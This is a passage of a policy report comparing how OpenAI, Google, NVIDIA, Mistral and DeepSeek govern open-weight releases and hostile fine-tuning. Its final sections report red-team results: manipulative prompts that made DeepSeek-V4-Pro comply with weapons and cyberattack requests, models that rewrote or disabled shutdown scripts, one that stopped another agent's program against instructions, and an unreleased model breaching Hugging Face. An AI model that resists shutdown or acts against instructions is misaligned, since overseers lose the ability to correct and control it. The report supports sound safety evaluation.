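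On the best reading, therefore, the framework would have blocked a public release unless OpenAI could satisfy this exception. OpenAI's leadership would still have made the final decision.

### Later open releases

In October 2025 OpenAI released two gpt-oss-safeguard models, which it made by fine-tuning the two gpt-oss models. The new models classify text according to a written policy that the user supplies, such as a forum's rules on harassment. OpenAI advised against using them as chatbots but tested them in that role because people can use an open model however they like.

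OpenAI did not repeat the hostile fine-tuning for these models. In its technical report, it argued that its earlier worst-case estimates still applied because it had added no new biological or cybersecurity data. This is consistent with a footnote in the framework, under which models that OpenAI fine-tunes, distils or compresses from one below High ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that their capability has risen significantly. The argument is convincing here because an attacker who wanted a model to advise on weapons could start from the original gpt-oss. It would be weaker for a model released years later, after fine-tuning methods had improved.

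Privacy Filter followed in April 2026. It is a small open-weight model that finds and masks personal information such as names and bank account numbers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026). Users can customise it, but a model this specialised could not plausibly reach the High threshold. OpenAI's framework covers only deployments that could plausibly reach a threshold, so it did not require a hostile fine-tuning test.

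OpenAI's list of releases from July to early November 2026 includes no open-weight model. gpt-oss is the only one of these releases for which OpenAI needed a new worst-case test.

### A standing rule with one full use

The test applied an existing rule, since OpenAI had written the expectation of fine-tuning into its framework before gpt-oss existed. But OpenAI has fully applied that rule only once, to a model that passed, so there is little evidence of what the company will do when a model fails.

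The framework had already become more permissive about High models in general. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the version before April 2025 barred the release of models above "medium" risk. The new version lets OpenAI release a High model with adequate safeguards. The change matters for hosted models but less for open weights, where few safeguards could justify a release.

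In May 2026 OpenAI published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European legal requirements. It repeats the High threshold for biology almost word for word under the name "Tier 2". It commits OpenAI to considering a model's "release and distribution strategy" when choosing safeguards, but has no rule on open weights or on fine-tuning by outsiders.

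Two of its provisions could still help. OpenAI must include appropriate safety margins when it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and it must record the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might no longer hold. An outsider making a much more capable derivative is an obvious example. The older framework, which OpenAI (2026) called "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, stayed in force alongside the new one.

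In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise these rules, after one of its unreleased models breached Hugging Face's systems and another, Astra, showed signs of reaching Critical in cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the existing document dates from 2023. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promises stronger monitoring, alignment and security during training and deployment. It does not mention open weights, so the revision could turn the existing document's brief reference to fine-tuning into a firm requirement, leave it unchanged or remove it.

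It is also unclear who would run the next test. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

OpenAI was still using the existing thresholds in September, when *Path to Astra* rated Astra as the company's first Critical model for cybersecurity. An open model with similar hacking ability would be over the High threshold before anyone fine-tuned it. Its release would then depend on which safeguards could justify publishing such weights, a question OpenAI was able to avoid with gpt-oss.

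## The rules of Google, NVIDIA and Mistral

Google may publish the weights of a model above its danger threshold if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. OpenAI avoided the question of whether to publish such a model when it released gpt-oss. The chip maker NVIDIA also releases open models, but it scores their risks without considering whether people can download them. The French company Mistral had published no framework by June 2026.

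| Question | Google | NVIDIA | Mistral, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the rules cover open weights? | Yes, as an exception to the security rules | Yes, but openness earns no points | No framework |
| Do they cover changes by others? | As a reason to guard weights | Only in NVIDIA's own fine-tuning tool | Usage policy excludes open models |
| Must the company test after hostile fine-tuning? | No | No | No published rule |
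| Who decides? | An unnamed "governance function" | Engineers, a manager or a committee, depending on the risk | No published structure |

### Google's capability levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, centres on Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm if Google took no precautions. In biology, for example, a model reaches the level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to increase expected harm on a severe scale. In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels for significant but less than severe harm.

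Google measures this help against a world without generative AI, so other companies' releases can't change the level, just as they can't change OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biology. But they can affect what Google decides once a model reaches a level. Google then estimates the risk that remains after its safeguards, and it may consider whether other public models are equally capable and less well protected. If they are, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little, so its decision can rest on marginal risk.

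### The exception for open weights

Before releasing a model that has reached a critical level, Google normally has to reduce the risk to an acceptable level with safeguards and protect the weights from theft. For biology, hacking and manipulation, it recommends enough security to resist insiders and well-resourced groups other than governments. An open release can't meet the security requirement, so Google waives it where "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks".

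Google acknowledges in its framework that releasing weights may let people remove any safeguard and reach the dangerous capabilities underneath. But it doesn't explain which benefits of a release count, how to weigh them against deaths or damage, or by how much they must outweigh the harm. OpenAI's framework doesn't allow this trade-off between benefits and harm.

The exception also applies however capable the model is. One of Google's levels covers models that can fully automate the work of any team at Google that improves AI. Google recommends exceptional security for such a model, because someone with the weights and enough computing power could soon build something far more dangerous. Google is very unlikely to publish that model, but no rule in the framework would prevent it.

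The condition on safeguards still applies to an open release, and it is hard to meet if read strictly. Of the safeguards Google gives as examples, only safety training comes with the weights. The others are monitoring, account moderation, finding and patching ways around the safeguards, user verification, and rewards for people who report flaws. When estimating the remaining risk, Google may also consider how likely someone is to deactivate its safeguards and whether the model's capabilities will improve after the assessment.

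For open weights, an assessor should treat deactivation as close to certain. Young's edits removed nearly all refusals from Google's own Gemma 4 31B. A Google model above a critical level should therefore pass only if something other than refusals keeps the risk down, such as gaps in the model's knowledge, good defences in society, or the existence of similar models elsewhere. However, Google says only that an assessment "could" take deactivation and later improvement into account, so this strict reading is optional.

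### What Google tests

Google uses "early warning evaluations" to check a model against its levels. It tries to give the model suitable agent software, extra computing power and "other augmentations", so that the results reflect the systems people are likely to build with it. Fine-tuning could count as an augmentation, but Google doesn't mention it, so the framework covers attackers who add tools to a model better than it covers those who retrain it.

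Google makes a good argument for the missing test in a note about a different risk. It says that other people may put much more effort into drawing out a model's capabilities than Google puts into assessing them, so evaluations have to be conservative. This applies especially to open weights.

The gap matters most just below a threshold. Under the framework, a model that reaches no level is acceptable for release, because it should lack the abilities to contribute substantially to serious harm. On the invented scale used earlier, where the danger level is 70, an open model might score 68 in Google's tests and 74 after a competent team fine-tuned it. Google would deem the model acceptable based on the 68 and never weigh the benefits of openness against the risks.

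Google does set an "alert threshold" slightly below each critical level, which might flag the model. But that gap is meant to allow for progress between assessments, and Google doesn't specify its size or widen it for open weights. In this example, a gap of 5 points would flag the model, but a gap of 1 point would not.

Google treats versions of a model as the same model if their abilities come mainly from the same foundational training. By that definition, Google would find it hard to argue that a copy of Gemma is a separate model because someone else removed its refusals. But the duty to retest arises when Google itself deploys a new version. If someone else uploads a more dangerous version, Google might learn of it through its monitoring and revise its assessment, but it could no longer withdraw that version.

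### Whether the levels bind Gemma

Google's framework never names Gemma, the company's family of open-weight models. It covers frontier models, which Google defines as those whose general abilities "near or exceed those of other Google models". This most naturally means a comparison with Google's best models, the closed Gemini series, which would leave a Gemma model well behind Gemini outside the main rules. Read literally, though, the definition covers nearly every new model, since almost any of them beats some older one.

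If "frontier" is defined by rank, a model can become dangerous without counting as frontier, because the leading models improve too. Suppose the danger level is a score of 70, and this year Gemini scores 65 and Gemma 45. Two years later, Gemini scores 95 and Gemma 75. Gemma is now above the danger level, but it is still 20 points behind Gemini, so it still might not count as a frontier model.

Google could catch this with a lighter assessment, which its rules allow it to run on models behind the frontier to find out whether they need a full one. The lighter assessment looks at features such as a model's origin, size and scores on general benchmarks, and a Gemma scoring 75 would presumably stand out. But this assessment is optional. It would be safer to require a full assessment of any open model whose general scores approach those of the first Gemini model to reach a critical level.

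### Who decides at Google

Before a model that has reached a level goes to the public, "the appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable. Google doesn't identify this body. In its one short paragraph on governance, Google says that it has clearly allocated responsibilities and conducts legal, compliance and safety reviews.

An analysis of the April update, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new tracked levels and tighter security but called the governance section thin and noted that the framework relies on internal judgement. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found it unclear which body inside Google could halt a deployment independently of its executives.

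If an unknown committee makes a poor decision about a hosted model, Google can reverse it. An open release under the exception would be irreversible and would depend on a judgement not based on numbers, so it matters a good deal whether the people making that judgement are also responsible for Gemma's popularity.

### How NVIDIA sorts its models

Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025) set out NVIDIA's rules in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, which has applied since August 2025. They write that NVIDIA is not developing any frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models that exceed the most advanced existing ones. This definition is so narrow that it would exclude even Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model of December 2026, which trails the best closed models.

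NVIDIA still applies its ordinary risk process to everything it makes. A team first scores the product from 1 to 5 on its intended use, capabilities and autonomy. The highest of the three scores becomes the product's risk category, which determines who has to approve it.

| Category | Example of capability | Example of autonomy | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Translation | Answers requests through an API | Engineers record test results |
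| 2 | Text generation | Predictable agent | Engineers record test results |
| 3 | Molecule discovery | Unpredictable agent | Engineers also record safeguards, with periodic review |
| 4 | Wide variety of distinct abilities | Autonomous agent with human oversight | Business unit leader approves |
| 5 | Wide variety of undefined abilities | Autonomous agent without user approval | Independent committee approves |

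A model's score depends heavily on how the team describes it. A language model that generates text, has no intended industry and answers requests through an API scores 2, and engineers only need to write down their results. If the team describes the same model as having a wide variety of undefined abilities, it scores 5 and has to go before a committee (Simkin and colleagues give NVIDIA's AI ethics committee as an example). The second description suits an open general-purpose model better, since its developer can't know what other people will do with it.

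A team can bring a model down from 5 to 4 by testing it for a well-defined use and then technically restricting it to that use. This is reasonable for software inside a car, but it shouldn't count for downloadable weights, because anyone who downloads them can remove the restriction.

### How NVIDIA scores a hazard

For products that need a closer look, NVIDIA scores each hazard separately:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

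Frequency ranges from 1 to 4, and each of the other four terms ranges from 0.5 to 2. A hazard scores higher if it lasts longer, strikes faster, or is harder to detect or predict. The lowest possible score is 1 × (0.5 + 0.5) × (0.5 + 0.5) = 1, and the highest is 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 64.

The formula contains no term for how many people a hazard could hurt. A very unlikely biological attack that is sudden, permanent, hidden until it happens and impossible to predict scores 1 × 4 × 4 = 16. A frequent but intermittent software fault with middling ratings for speed, detection and predictability also scores 16 (4 × 2 × 2). This comparison is misleading, even though Simkin and colleagues say that comparing risks is more useful than looking at the exact number for a single risk, which offers little insight. The formula may work well enough for cameras and robots, but it isn't suited to deciding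 whether to publish a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe.

Openness has no term either, though it can affect the score indirectly, through the safeguards. Simkin and colleagues give an illustrative example of a model that attackers could use to spread disinformation. The hazard scores 49 at first, and three measures reduce it to 5: blocking toxic prompts, limiting how fast people can send requests, and hiding a watermark in the output. (The formula can't actually produce 49. The nearest possible score is 48.)

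The reduction from 49 to 5 applies only to a hosted service. Someone running downloaded weights doesn't have to use a prompt filter or a rate limit, and can usually generate text without the watermark, so the hazard is back near 49. A team would see this difference only if it scored the hosted and downloadable versions separately.

Simkin and colleagues recognise that there are fewer opportunities to reduce risk once a model is available for download, and say that teams need to consider this carefully. But they set no separate threshold for downloadable models and don't require a separate score. Several of their measures would also fail after an open release, including rolling a model back to an earlier version, checking the identity of heavy users and, as a last resort, deleting the model.

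### Fine-tuning by others

NVIDIA plans to restrict how people fine-tune frontier models in NeMo Customizer, its tool for adapting models, to make it harder to retrain a model on dangerous tasks or to reduce how often it refuses. This would protect against someone who uses NVIDIA's service, but anyone with the weights can use a different tool.

If one of NVIDIA's models shows frontier abilities before release, the company will "initially" restrict the weights to essential staff. Simkin and colleagues don't explain what would have to happen before NVIDIA could publish them.

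They also do not include a hostile fine-tuning test. Before release, NVIDIA gives top priority to Garak, a free program that runs many known attacks against a model. It also uses public benchmarks, including one on hazardous knowledge, and human testers who try to provoke harmful answers. Like Meta's refusal tests, these methods reveal little about what the model could do after retraining.

NVIDIA (2026) released Nemotron 3.5 Lightning in August and describes Nemotron as a family of models with open weights, training data and recipes. The model card lists "long-running autonomous agents" among the model's best uses. Under NVIDIA's table, a product built for that purpose belongs in category 4 or 5, while plain text generation belongs in category 2.

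Publishing the data and recipes has advantages for safety, since outsiders can look for hazardous material in the training data, which they can't do with most open models. But it may also make modification easier, because a team that knows how NVIDIA trained the model has less to work out. Anyone testing the model against hostile fine-tuning should therefore assume that the attacker has the recipes.

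NVIDIA's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B*, a card for a model made by Mistral, tells people who build products that using foundation and fine-tuned models in an AI system requires additional testing with data from the intended use. This is good advice for users such as hospitals, but it does not stop an attacker.

### Mistral and the European code

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral to publish a safety framework, as the company had promised at Seoul.

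Mistral signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to the European Commission's list of signatories (2025). The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the safety duties in EU law apply only to models that pose "systemic risk", which at present means models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Mistral lists both Mistral Large 3 and Mistral Medium 3.5 as general-purpose AI models, with no mention of systemic risk. If that classification is right, the code's safety and security chapter doesn't cover either model.

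It is harder to tell whether Mistral Large 4 crosses the 10<sup>25</sup>-operation threshold. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that Mistral trained it from scratch for about two months on 4,000 of NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell chips. Sixty days on 4,000 chips is about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> chip-seconds. To reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations, each chip would have to average roughly 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. That is about a fifth of its advertised speed for the arithmetic commonly used in training, a rate that is often reached in large training runs. This rough estimate puts Large 4 near or over the threshold. Crossing it would bring safety duties that Mistral avoided under its earlier classifications.

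Even then, the gap Gomes identified in European law around small modifications would remain. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) adds that the official guidelines don't settle who is responsible for making sure such modifications comply with the law.

### What Mistral tells people who modify its models

Mistral's *Usage Policy* (2025) bans weapons development and other misuse of its hosted products. It does not apply to Mistral's open-source models or to products that customers run on their own machines. The penalties are suspending or closing an account, which does not affect someone who has only downloaded a model. A separate licence can still impose conditions.

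In the policy, Mistral also says that technology should be as neutral as possible and that it wants users to choose controls suited to their own needs. This approach works when the user and the possible victim want the same thing, as when a bank controls what its own assistant may tell customers. It does little to protect a third party whom the user intends to harm.

Mistral supplies some of those controls. In August 2026 it released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that classifies harmful text and images. A company that fine-tunes a Mistral model can put Shieldstral in front of it to recover part of the protection of a hosted service, but an attacker would leave it out.

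Documentation for the models themselves appears thinner. The European Open Source AI Index (2026) lists no paper for Large 3 and describes its model card as mostly instructions for running the model. But the entry links to another company's model card, so the description may be a mistake.

### The release of Large 4

Mistral prepared more for the release of Large 4. It opened a public preview on 6 October 2026 and planned to publish the weights three weeks later. Franzen reports that developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities would test the model in the meantime. This staged release, of the kind that Tse and colleagues recommend for their yellow zone, gave defenders a short head start.

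Mistral released the weights of Large 4 at the end of October, but they differed slightly from those tested at the start of the preview. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that three weeks of extra training had raised the model's scores in coding and cyber defence. If outside testers examined only the preview version, their results would understate the final version's abilities in the area where more skill is most likely to be dangerous. Mistral could have avoided this by giving testers the final weights a week or two before the public release.

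Defensive and offensive security skills overlap heavily, because a flaw that a model finds so it can be fixed is also one that an attacker could exploit. Mistral says Large 4 leads other open models on benchmarks of coding and defensive security, and advertises that users can customise it and run it themselves. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that the company is pitching it to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI.

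This makes the marginal-risk argument harder for Mistral to make about offensive cyber skills, though it looks good on general ability. Lambert wrote in mid-October that Meta had released the weights of a smarter model before Mistral could publish its own, and several Chinese models were stronger still. But if Large 4 is the best open model for cyber defence, an attacker may have no equally good open model for closely related offensive skills. Mistral would need to compare its fine-tuned model with fine-tuned rivals on offensive tasks, because an average score doesn't show how they differ on those tasks.

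### Last place in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute put Mistral last of nine companies in its summer 2026 index. Mistral scored 0.33 out of 4.3, an F. It failed in five of the six areas, including risk assessment and safety frameworks, and got a D− for sharing information. DeepSeek and xAI also failed overall. Google DeepMind came third with 2.01, a C, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. The index did not cover NVIDIA.

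The institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators from public documents, benchmark results and a survey of the companies. Seven experts then graded each company in each area against absolute standards. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

This method supports the general finding about Mistral better than the exact ranking. Five other companies returned the survey but Mistral didn't, so the experts had less information about it. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether all seven experts thought Mistral did worse than DeepSeek, which scored 0.47, or whether one harsh grade put it lower. Evidence collection ended on 3 June, before Mistral released Shieldstral or previewed Large 4.

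The index also covers much more than the handling of open weights, including user privacy, military use and whistleblower protection. Only one indicator is specifically about protecting safeguards from fine-tuning. The institute also grades companies' plans for preventing existential catastrophe and criticises Mistral's leaders for playing down such risks. Someone who thinks those risks are remote could reasonably discount that part of the grade. Mistral's lack of a framework is harder to excuse, because the company had promised one.

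### Missing rules and missing tests

A company may test its models with hostile fine-tuning even if its framework doesn't require it. Google's researchers could have fine-tuned Gemma 4 as an attacker would before releasing it, and NVIDIA's testers could have done the same with Nemotron. A government authority might have tried it on Large 4 during the preview and told only Mistral the result.

A detailed account of a particular release would be better evidence. If a company describes its dangerous-capability tests at length but mentions none done after fine-tuning, it probably didn't run any, since a good result would have been worth reporting. A direct statement is better still. For example, Meta admitted in the Muse Glimmer card that it had inferred two of its ratings from an older model.

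An F in an index is closer to the evidence from a missing rule, because the experts can give credit only for what they can see, and a company that tests in private looks much like one that doesn't test. The company can clear this up fairly easily by publishing which version it fine-tuned, roughly how much data and computing power it used, and how the result compared with its threshold. It can publish all of this without giving attackers instructions.

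Until then, a hospital choosing a model or a regulator reviewing a release shouldn't accuse Google, NVIDIA or Mistral of skipping the test and shouldn't assume that a modified version is safe.

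## The rules of DeepSeek and other Chinese developers

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy on when a model is too dangerous to offer for download. Google deals with that question through an exception to its security rules, and Mistral had not published an answer as of June. DeepSeek's conditions get stricter as a model approaches the capabilities of the world's best models, and its evaluators must test every model meant for open release with the company's outer filters removed. The policy does not seem to require testing after hostile fine-tuning.

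The file was gone from DeepSeek's website by the next day. Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (观察者网, 2026) reported the removal without giving a reason, relying on copies that people had saved on social media. A later article, ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), treats the policy as current and does not mention the removal. Many developers had worried that DeepSeek was about to stop opening its models, so the company may have wanted to reword the text, or it may have posted it too early. Until DeepSeek explains the removal or restores the file, the policy is good evidence of what the company was planning in early December but weaker evidence of the rules it will follow.

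### Four risk areas

DeepSeek assesses each model for four kinds of severe risk:

- **Cyberattacks**: whether the model could carry out attacks on a large scale.
- **Chemical and biological risks**: whether it makes such weapons easier to design, obtain, spread or use.
- **Harmful manipulation**: whether it could persuade or deceive large numbers of people, or sway those who make important decisions.
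- **Loss of control**: whether people could become unable to steer, change or shut down the model reliably. According to Zhao (赵, 2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, this includes models that copy or improve themselves, deceive people, seek power or resist changes to their goals.

Evaluators grade the model separately in each area and disregard its overall ranking, because an average can hide one dangerous strength.

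In each area they ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. According to Liu (刘, 2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, DeepSeek asks about tendencies because a model that can deceive people is a different case from one that is also inclined to.

A model's capabilities matter most for deliberate misuse of open weights, since an attacker can cheaply retrain a model that refuses harmful requests. Its tendencies matter more for loss of control, because the person running the model usually wants it to behave well.

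DeepSeek assesses its hosted service and its downloadable weights separately. ChinaTechNews reports that approval for the hosted service does not carry over to an open release.

### The three levels

DeepSeek bases the grade in each area on how the model compares with other companies' models, both the strongest ones that anyone can download and the leading ones offered only through a controlled interface.

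| Level | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | The model passes the ordinary assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open model, but below the frontier models | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, a test without service-level safeguards, consideration of a staged release, committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier models | Red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin, committee approval |

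A red-line analysis compares the remaining risk with a level that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. If a model reaches L3 in even one area, the company may not publish its weights unless the analysis finds a gap between the two and staff record it.

Suppose the strongest open model scores 55 for hacking on the invented scale used earlier, the best closed model scores 66, and the danger level is 70. A DeepSeek model scoring 52 is L1, and DeepSeek can publish it after an ordinary assessment. A model scoring 58 is L2 and needs the committee's approval. A model scoring 67 is L3, and whether DeepSeek can publish it depends on whether 3 points below the danger level is a large enough margin.

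DeepSeek gives no number for the margin. ChinaTechNews reports that the company relies on expert judgement rather than fixed limits and does not promise to publish its full margin analyses. Cheng (程, 2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that DeepSeek must still use every model card to confirm that it assessed the model under the policy, name the risk areas, summarise the results (including any from outside testers) and give the reasons for release.

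At L2, DeepSeek's staff must prioritize safeguards that still work after release. This is the closest DeepSeek comes to a rule about modified versions. Of the safeguards it lists, removing dangerous material from the training data is the most likely to last. However, staff only have to prioritize lasting safeguards, so DeepSeek could comply without having any that are strong enough.

If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will pause the release, switch to a different version of the model, or remove the dangerous capability, according to Phoenix Tech's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

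### How other companies' releases move the levels

An L1 model is by definition below the best open model, so releasing it can't raise the level of the best open model, at least as measured by tests. The gradual rise that a plain marginal-risk rule allows can therefore happen only through L2 and L3 releases, which must also pass a red-line analysis. This comes close to combining a marginal test with a fixed ceiling. DeepSeek also compares its models with both the best open model and closed ones, which fills the gap in the approach of Tse and colleagues.

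But L1 has no red-line analysis of its own. If a competitor published an open model scoring 75, a DeepSeek model scoring 72 would be L1 even though it is above the danger level, and DeepSeek could publish it without the committee's approval. In the ordinary assessment, staff must record how much the model adds to existing risk, how much it contributes to the accumulated total, the severity and likelihood of each harm, and how uncertain they are. This assessment might still stop the release, but only if staff treated the accumulated total as a reason to refuse.

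Waiting can also lower a model's level without making it safer. The model scoring 58 is L2 while the best open model scores 55. If Moonshot releases an open model a month later that scores 60, the unchanged DeepSeek model drops to L1. Many companies could move the boundary this way. *Red Lines* (2026), an American paper that describes China's advanced AI as a growing threat to US national security, counted at least seven Chinese developers releasing highly capable systems with open weights.

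L2 may be a narrow band. If open models trail in some risk area by as little as Raschka found on general ability, L2 would cover about three months of progress. If open models caught up, L2 would disappear, and any open-weight candidate that matched the leader would go straight to L3.

It is hard for DeepSeek to compare its model fairly with closed rivals because it can test them only through their interfaces, where filters may block the relevant questions. Blocked answers would lower a rival's score and make DeepSeek's model look closer to the frontier than it is, which is at least an error on the side of caution.

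The choice of tests also affects how capable a model appears. DeepSeek's technical report presented V4 as competitive with frontier American models, but CAISI found that it did worse on several tests missing from that report, including one on hacking. A developer wants its model to look strong to customers, but has a reason to make it look weak if it wants to avoid a red-line analysis. To address this conflict, DeepSeek keeps the teams that run safety evaluations organisationally separate from those that manage releases.

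### A test without filters

The press accounts differ on which models DeepSeek must test without service-level safeguards. Cheng lists this test only among the conditions for L2, while Guancha, Liu, Zhao and TechNode all report that DeepSeek requires it for every model it plans to open. The broader requirement seems more likely, since it is compatible with Cheng's account if DeepSeek repeats the test as a formal condition at L2. Exempting L1 models would also be odd, because people who download them get no filters either.

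But the evaluators leave the weights unchanged, so this is not an adversarial fine-tuning test. The model that scored 52 in the example might score 61 if a competent team fine-tuned it for hacking. DeepSeek would still grade it L1 based on its original score, and nobody would have to do a red-line analysis.

None of these accounts mentions a test after fine-tuning, although several describe the unfiltered test in some detail. The policy probably doesn't require DeepSeek to retrain models as an attacker would, because it would be surprising for every account to omit that. However, the published file was a summary of an internal framework, and DeepSeek's staff may have fuller instructions. On the public evidence, DeepSeek takes responsibility for the weights as released but has not committed to measuring what the models could do after others modify them.

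### Borrowed red lines

DeepSeek takes its red lines from the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Guancha reports that the framework contains five red lines for DeepSeek's four risk areas. Concordia assesses chemical and biological risks separately, which would explain the fifth. The framework defines each risk by deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability, which are three of the four factors in Tse and colleagues' November guide for open models. Publishing a model's weights widens where it can run and who can misuse it, so a single result can't apply to both of DeepSeek's channels.

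Tse and colleagues measure enabling capability after hostile fine-tuning. DeepSeek's red-line analysis seems to lack this test, which it would have included if DeepSeek had used their definition. The guide appeared only weeks before DeepSeek's policy, so there may not have been time to adopt it. A careful assessor could reach the same result under the general framework, because a well-funded team is one possible threat source and would retrain the model, but the assessor would have to choose to consider that case.

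### Who approves a release

An AI science and technology ethics committee supervises the policy, and weights at L2 or above cannot be released without its approval. Its members, of whom there must be at least seven, including a chair and two vice-chairs, come from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee can invite outside experts when it thinks they are needed.

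On paper, this committee is stronger than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which only makes recommendations. But its seven members all work for DeepSeek, and some come from the teams that build and sell the models. It is hard to know whether they would block a release the chief executive wanted, and no case under the policy has been reported yet.

DeepSeek begins the document by recommitting to open weights. It argues that, besides the usual benefits for research and data privacy, open weights let defenders build their own tools, so society depends less on any single provider. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek weighs these defensive benefits against misuse. But unlike Google's exception, the L3 rule as reported does not let benefits make up for a missing safety margin.

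After release, DeepSeek will follow public reports and research about its models and take complaints through a published contact. It plans to repeat its assessments at major updates and to adjust its training data or methods if safety scores fall. These steps can improve only the next model. DeepSeek also promises licence and usage terms that cover the harms in its policy, which is hard to reconcile with the permissive MIT licence it mostly uses.

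### How easily V4-Pro's safeguards gave way

Outside tests of DeepSeek's models give some idea of the risks the policy has to address. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026), a report for FAR.AI, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro with requests for help with cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model refused every direct request, but when the researchers used three kinds of manipulative prompt, it complied in 98 to 100 per cent of cases in every area.

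None of the attacks required specialist skill. The quickest took about 15 minutes and the slowest about two and a half hours. One reused a trick posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked on V4-Pro without any changes. The model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while under attack.

Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's own interface and did not alter the weights, but their result is still relevant to modified versions. If a paragraph of text can defeat a model's refusals, an attacker hardly needs to remove them by fine-tuning, and testers who use such prompts on the unmodified weights will come close to measuring what a version without refusals could do. Struppek and colleagues point out that such a prompt will also keep working on copies people have already downloaded.

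### Concordia's assessment of the August version

DeepSeek then commissioned Concordia AI to assess a newer version, and the resulting *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) appeared in late November. Concordia designed, ran and interpreted the tests. It says that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings and that the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. Concordia is not fully independent, since it helped write the red lines that DeepSeek now uses and wrote its own open-weight guide with Zhipu, whose GLM-5.3 was one of the comparison models. But the report contains enough unflattering results to suggest that Concordia was not lenient with its client.

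The team tested the model with and without extra guardrails, and compared the results with those of DeepSeek's April version, GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol. The team also checked whether the benchmark questions had appeared in the model's training data, and read the logs for signs that refusals or shortcuts had distorted the scores.

In all five areas, V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of both the best closed model and the best open one. It could help people find and exploit security flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on some benchmarks, and Concordia thinks it may help people troubleshoot laboratory work and interpret DNA and protein sequences. It had extensive chemistry knowledge, though less than the strongest models. It was worse at covert manipulation than its predecessor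 and less likely to try to persuade people on harmful topics, but still clearly more likely to try than the other models.

Based on these findings, V4 Pro would be L1 in every area, and DeepSeek could publish it without a red-line analysis or a committee vote. But V4 Pro outperforms people on some biology tests, so an L1 grade doesn't mean a model is harmless.

Safeguards were the weaker part. When attackers adapted their prompts to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. With them, the model was at least as safe as comparable open models. Concordia concludes that a less capable model is not necessarily safer to deploy, especially with open weights and no external guardrails.

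NVIDIA's *deepseek v4 pro 0813* (2026) records that the weights had been on Hugging Face since 13 August. The assessment came out more than three months later, too late to affect the release. Concordia also worked entirely through an interface, without access to the model's internals, so it could not fine-tune the weights. This seems a missed opportunity, because anyone with enough computing power could have downloaded the weights and trained them.

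### Resisting shutdown

Concordia's most widely reported result concerns loss of control. Without guardrails, V4 Pro rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40 per cent of the relevant cases, compared with 12 per cent with guardrails. The 40 per cent figure is the relevant one for downloaded weights.

The figures need careful interpretation because Concordia often saw signs that the model knew it was being tested, including on the shutdown resistance benchmark, and this might make a model behave better or worse than usual. Concordia also found little ability to replicate, improve itself or act covertly for long, so a model that tampers with a shutdown script is still far from one that escapes human control.

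A second Chinese group, Fangcun AI, found similar results in a different model. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes the group's 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Fangcun, a Beijing organisation whose core members come from Tsinghua University, took no money from DeepSeek and used the public interface. The model disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent. The rate fell to 2 per cent when the testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown. Like Concordia, Fangcun warned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated.

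The drop to 2 per cent is encouraging for open weights, because anyone who runs a model can add an instruction, while few people can rebuild DeepSeek's guardrails. But instructions did not always work. In one long task, the same model stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory, even though the testers had told it not to interfere.

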